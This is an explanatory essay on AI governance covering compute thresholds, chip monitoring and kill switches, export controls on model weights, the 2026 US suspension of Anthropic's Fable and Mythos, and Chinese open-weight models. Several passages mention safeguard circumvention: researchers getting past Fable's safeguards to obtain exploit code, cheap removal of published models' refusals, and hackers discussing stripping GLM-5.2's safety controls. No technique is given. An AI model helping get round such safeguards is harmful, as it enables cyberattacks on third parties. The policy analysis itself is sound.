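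In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights this way, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The training text was a trillion tokens long, and training usually takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the run used roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26.

A much larger secret project might use 29 sites with 1,000 H100s each. Each site would need about 1.4 megawatts, less than many ordinary factories use, so satellites would be far less likely to reveal the project. But its organisers would still have to obtain 29,000 chips, and to staff and connect every site. Distributed training therefore weakens detection more than it weakens export controls, which would make a reliable register of chip sales more important.

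### Frontier models below the legal threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for frontier models at 10^26. DeepSeek's V3 was trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, showed how badly the higher threshold now fits. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responds to an OpenAI proposal to pace AI development partly by how well models predict text. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports the disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to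 stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in a single training run.

Some of the world's best models can therefore fall outside rules that cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that has trained one model above that threshold might still have duties as a frontier developer, but a newcomer that used only efficient methods might have none. Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026.

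David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objects that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations would raise costs for smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks associated leading models with about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold. Kaplan's disclosure four days later implies that the gap is less than tenfold for most of the year's Claude models. A run of 10^25 operations would cost about $21 million at $3 an hour for each H100, so the rule wouldn't affect hobbyists but could burden a start-up.

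A lower threshold would cover many more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to handle many models or keep raising the threshold.

Raising the computing threshold makes sense if the aim is to supervise the few most advanced developers, but regulators trying to control a fixed capability would have to keep lowering it. The table shows how much computation a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would need in later years if efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated.

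| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed for a 100-day run | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| **1** | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | 7 MW |
| **2** | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | 1 MW |
| **3** | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 | 0.2 MW |

At that rate, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would give regulators only about 15 more months. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had recommended that regulators update thresholds and combine them with other measures. Tests of what a model can do would complement thresholds well, since they don't depend on how efficiently the model was trained.

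Treaties based on monitoring large groups of chips have a similar problem. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for such proposals. One of them, Plan A, depended on countries being able to share better training methods safely because inspectors would be watching every site large enough to use them. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that "most" Claude models doesn't mean all, and guessed that the strongest had used more than 10^26 operations. A third thought a pause might still work, but for less time, because secret projects would be easier than Plan A's designers had assumed. This last view seems the fairest, since a treaty could set its limits well below 10^26, but it would have to cover more sites and would stop working sooner.

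### Why developers still need so many chips

Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. These claims are compatible because the final training run is only a small part of the work. Developers use chips to test ideas, many of which fail, and to generate training data. They also need many chips to serve customers.

At $3 an hour for each H100, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $210 million. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that in the third quarter of 2026 computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. That run would account for about 2% of the quarter's spending.

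A country with few chips can therefore do an occasional large training run, but far fewer experiments than a country with many. This is a disadvantage for a developer trying to lead, but it matters less to one who follows, because others have already run the experiments and may have published the results.

Inspectors would also have to monitor more than the famous AI companies. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Cloud companies and many other owners held enough of the rest to train a frontier model.

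### Chips that report on their users

Several proposals would build the checks into the chips. The simplest, and the closest to routine use, is to verify a chip's location. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could help customers track where their chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location checking for exported chips. Location checks could reveal smuggling, but not what a chip was computing.

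More ambitious designs would restrict what a chip can do. Sastry and colleagues discuss disabling chips remotely and requiring several parties to approve a training run. FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would pair an AI chip with a secure processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure to enforce agreed rules. It is still a proposal, and a state with a good laboratory could spend years looking for ways around such features.

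Nvidia's attempt to limit how its gaming cards were used is a discouraging precedent. In 2021 it sold cards designed to slow down when used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by May 2022 a mining company had found a way to unlock nearly all the others. Engineers could build much stronger protection for a treaty, but states would try much harder than cryptocurrency miners did to break it.

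Companies could start by keeping records, which requires no new hardware. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job and the chip-hours it used, then publish how much computing goes to making models more capable. They think companies could cheat the basic version too easily for it to verify a slowdown, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with a million H100s, 6% would be 60,000 chips, enough for two runs of 10^26 operations at once.

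The main objection is that a system that can identify forbidden work may also expose lawful work. Records of a chip's activity could reveal a hospital's data or a company's trade secrets, and hackers or a hostile government might misuse a remote off switch. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and argued that adding them would make everyone less secure. A country that suspects Washington of spying through a chip has a good reason to buy or build a different one.

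Researchers have looked for checks that reveal less. Baker draws on a 2023 design by Yonadav Shavit, in which chips occasionally save a short fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, but the chip's owner would later have to show inspectors a training run that accounts for it. Sastry and colleagues would also exempt small-scale computing, which would protect most people's privacy and leave most uses of published models unmonitored.

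### Why running a published model escapes the check

If a secret project uses a share f of the chips at a site, and inspectors examine n chips at random, the chance that they find at least one of the project's chips is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a site has 100,000 H100s and somebody secretly uses 29,000 of them for training, checking ten chips at random would uncover the project about 97% of the time. If somebody instead runs Kimi K3 there on the 64 chips its developer recommends, ten checks would find one of those chips only 0.6% of the time, and even 1,000 checks would succeed less than half the time. Inspectors who did find the model would still have to work out whether its user was a criminal or one of many people using it legally.

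Limits on training also come too late for a published model, which has already been trained. Removing its refusals takes so little computation that no practical threshold would cover it. Smuggling that barely helps a country reach the frontier can also supply many users, since 140,000 chips could run about 2,200 copies of K3.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the result of all the computation used to train it. Sastry and colleagues therefore want strong protection for weights, and controls in place before dangerous models are widely available.

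Chip controls can still slow a rival's progress to the frontier and give other countries warning of a very large project. They can also delay the first open model with a dangerous ability, because somebody has to train the model before publishing it. Sastry and colleagues suggest that such controls may affect when abilities spread more than whether they do. The delay ends once a developer that already has enough chips publishes such a model.

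## What happened when governments restricted AI models

By December 2026 governments had little experience of restricting AI models, as opposed to chips. The United States had forced two closed models off the market for less than three weeks, and China had begun registering some models before their developers released them abroad. Neither step seems to have stopped anyone from publishing a capable model. The closest precedent is the American attempt to control encryption software, which lasted much longer and mostly failed.

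### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, partly because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Companies needed a licence to sell it abroad, and officials usually approved mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits.

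A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, which is few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, mainly by using the idle time of about 120 workstations. The American version used 128-bit keys, which would have taken about 3 × 10^26 times as long to break the same way.

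Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. The export rules restricted software on a disk but not in a printed book, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a newer version from printed pages to make a legal international edition.

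Foreign programmers also wrote their own encryption software. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that they were losing sales, and that year a federal appeals panel ruled that the export controls on encryption source code violated free speech. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before a larger panel could rehear the case. Companies could then export most consumer encryption with keys of any length after a single review.

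While the controls lasted, many people abroad spent years using browsers with weak encryption because that was all American companies were allowed to ship. The rules did much less to stop anyone who deliberately looked for something stronger. They also left a security problem behind. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still make many browsers and websites use the weak keys the old rules had required.

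The spread of encryption software is good evidence that a government can't recall software once people have copied it. It is weaker evidence against withholding an AI model before publication, because one skilled programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, while training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Encryption also mainly protects people, so there was less reason to restrict it than to restrict a model that could help someone make a virus.

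### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It mostly concerned chips but also put some model weights under American export control for the first time. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone sending such weights to another country would have needed a licence.

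The rule exempted published weights. Tech Policy Press attributes this to the fact that a model's distribution can't be contained after publication. The Commerce Department had also judged that, at the time, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. The Nuclear Suppliers Group similarly doesn't control technical information that is already public. But a published centrifuge design gives its reader much less than published weights do.

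A second exemption covered closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a company could export the weights of any closed model trained with less, even though the normal limit was 10^26. There is little point in guarding an ability that anyone can download, but the exemption also meant that a foreign company could loosen American controls by publishing a better open-weight model.

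The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule had "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. Because companies never had to comply, nobody found out how well a licence requirement for weights would work. The rule's main threshold, 10^26 training operations, was meant to catch the most advanced models. It would have missed some of Anthropic's frontier models of 2026, which Kaplan disclosed took fewer operations than that to train.

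### How the United States shut down Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations working on cyber defence.

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that took effect at once. The company now needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, even a foreign employee in its American offices. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department can use such letters to impose a licence requirement on one company without first asking for public comment. It had used them before to block chip sales to China, but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

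Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order about foreigners therefore also cut off Americans, including defenders who were using Mythos to repair software.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the danger justified suspending access to Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the flaws minor and previously known. It also warns that applying the same standard to every company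 would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when Anthropic later tested them. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check. If the result is right, the shutdown did not keep this particular ability scarce. The government may still have worried that somebody would find a broader way around Fable's safeguards and expose hacking skills that no other public model had.

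Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a first group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day.

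Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to tell them quickly about serious ways around those safeguards. The government also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

The order worked quickly because Anthropic had kept the weights to itself. The company could withdraw the model within hours and later give every user the corrected version at the same time.

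### Whether using a model is an export

It was unclear whether the Commerce Department had the legal authority to issue the order. American export law covers technology as well as goods, and showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable only sends text and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

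Harvard Law Review doubts that this is an export. The department said in 2016 that having potential access to technology doesn't count as receiving it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department's letter to Anthropic also cited a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

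The government could reply that a foreign company might copy a model's abilities from its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with the way a skilled engineer can sometimes recover source code from finished software. The rules on showing technology to foreigners in the United States still exclude finished software, so the possibility of laborious copying may not be enough to make access to a model an export.

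Rozenshtein finds the government's case somewhat more plausible. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they provided the information needed to build a tool for cyberattacks. But this would justify blocking all foreigners only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop such answers, which was the point in dispute. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology under export law. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law didn't clearly cover such use.

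Export law applies much more clearly to the weights themselves, because a file sent abroad is plainly technology. But a closed model's users never receive that file, and the rules generally exempt software that its developer has published. The legal basis for export controls is therefore weakest for hosted models, which are the ones a government can most easily shut off.

### GLM-5.2 and the same weekend

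The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets almost anyone use and change it. Lawfare reports that Z.ai advertised the model's "borderless access", and that a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* dates the release of GLM-5.2's weights a few days later than the other accounts do, but anyone could download them while Fable was still offline. Within weeks, according to the R Street Institute, hackers on Russian-language sites were discussing how to remove GLM-5.2's safety controls.

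Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before 12 June, so only the advertising could have been a response to the shutdown, although people have described the model itself as the market's answer. GLM-5.2 also wasn't a full replacement for Mythos 5, which got much further in AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

For ordinary programming, though, GLM-5.2 was a serious alternative, and its users didn't have to worry that the US government would cut off their access. This gave foreign businesses another reason to choose the open model.

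### Calls to ban Chinese models

The argument about Chinese models intensified after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within a day, K3 replaced Fable 5 at the top of a popular ranking for one kind of programming, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table", and Lawfare reports that another proposal would have made companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Microsoft, Nvidia and many others signed a letter opposing broad restrictions.

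MacCarthy (2026) argues in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* for the same mandatory safety tests for every model, wherever it comes from. This is sensible if the worry is misuse, since a model that helps someone attack a power grid is equally dangerous whether it is American or Chinese. The tests address the fear of depending on a rival less fully, because American companies that use a safe Chinese model could still rely on China for the next version.

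Harvard Law Review mentions an executive order that lets agencies restrict imports of information technology from foreign adversaries. This order might suit Chinese models better than export controls suited Fable. But it relies on an emergency-powers law that forbids controls on "informational materials", and a company suing over the Fable shutdown argued that AI models fall into this category. Someone would probably make the same argument against restrictions on importing a file of model weights.

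### The House report

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation. They looked at how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese open-weight models.

Chinese models had become part of these companies' daily work. Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. Another version summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run.

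Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. Customs officers can count imported drones, and investigators can follow invoices for centrifuge parts, but a free download creates no customs record or invoice. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party compare the models to telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees think AI models will be harder to find than the equipment, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into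 other products.

AI models may well be harder to find than equipment on phone masts, but they may be easier to replace. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, which is inconvenient but doesn't require sending crews to thousands of sites. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer stops supporting it. Later versions are a bigger concern because some Chinese developers' new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

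The report also cites an unnamed American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in hacking. Epoch AI's broader index still showed a lag of six to seven months in October, but AISI's December tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro support the committees' conclusion.

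In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American ban wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the attacker didn't need an American company.

The report makes 12 recommendations, and Smalley (2026) lists the main ones in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*. Under these, the United States would support its own open-weight models and test Chinese ones systematically. Companies would document which models their products contain, and the government would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

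These proposals deal with dependence much better than with misuse. They could keep a Chinese model out of a water company's control room, where a hidden flaw might do great harm, but they wouldn't prevent a criminal from downloading the same model to attack the company. Z.ai is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may send it, but the listing didn't stop Z.ai from publishing models that Americans can use.

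### China's draft export controls

China's government was also considering restrictions. The Commerce Ministry discussed options with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai that went as far as forbidding public release, according to CNAS. Reuters reported the talks in early July. Nine days later, Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, but he also called for early-warning and emergency systems because AI was advancing so quickly.

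China's Ministry of Commerce proposed a milder restriction on 16 October 2026. Its *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source release or scientific papers. Like the American rule of 2025, it would not recall what people already have.

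A draft revision of China's export control catalogue would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and vary malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). A commerce ministry spokesperson warned that such tools could endanger China and other countries if non-state groups obtained them. According to the ministry, developers would need a licence to release restricted AI technology as open source, but would normally get it automatically and almost at once.

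The draft treats hosted models almost the opposite way from the American order of June. A Chinese company could let foreigners use a restricted model through its own online service without an export licence, because the technology would stay in China. It would need a licence to install the model on a customer's servers abroad, with easier terms if the developer used its own cloud there. This is closer to the traditional idea of an export, and it would let Chinese companies keep selling access.

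A few days later, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, made the limits for large models public. According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026), they apply to any model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations, has more than 2 trillion weights, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The draft would also ban exports of models trained on what China classes as core state data, whatever their size.

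The "top ten" test would cover leading models even if they were small and cheap to train. But like any test tied to the frontier, it would stop covering a dangerous model once enough competitors overtook it. The ban on malicious-code technology avoids this weakness because it depends on what the technology does.

The list was still a draft when public comments closed on 15 November. Since 16 October, developers have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, and this requirement lasts until the final list takes effect. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week and gained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. Neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters.

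So far registration seems to be a formality. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the requirement was in force, even though the model it was built from has 2.8 trillion weights. But officials could later refuse the licences they now grant automatically. If the draft becomes final, the Chinese government will have a routine way to block dangerous models before their release, which the United States lacks.

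### Where export law can still act

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still reduce the risks if applied only at the right chokepoints. The experience of 2025 and 2026 suggests where these are.

The best time to restrict a model is before it is published. American rules generally exempt published software, but they still control some encryption software and files for 3D-printing guns after somebody has posted them online. The Commerce Department could try to do the same for the weights of models that fail a safety test.

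Courts might object to restrictions on AI models, as they did to restrictions on encryption. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the constitutional right to free speech probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even so, they class limits on open release as a prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before it is published, and American judges are especially suspicious of these. A narrow rule with clear tests and a quick appeal would stand a better chance in court than an unexplained letter.

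A bigger problem for Washington is that the best open-weight models are Chinese. An American licence requirement could stop Amazon from publishing a dangerous successor to Ergo, but it could not stop Moonshot from publishing a dangerous successor to K3.1 Pro, for which China's export law matters most.

Governments can also restrict models through the companies that host them. The Fable order showed how fast this works when the developer keeps the weights. For an open model, officials could order American hosting sites to remove it and American cloud companies to stop running it. Published weights are generally exempt from export law, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law to authorize such an order. The order would also not cover foreign sites.

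Chips are legally the easiest thing to restrict because they are physical goods that cross a border. The Remote Access Security Act could extend export controls to foreigners who rent American chips over the internet. This might make it harder for a criminal group abroad to run a model as large as Kimi K3, but it would not stop the group from running a smaller model on a gaming computer.
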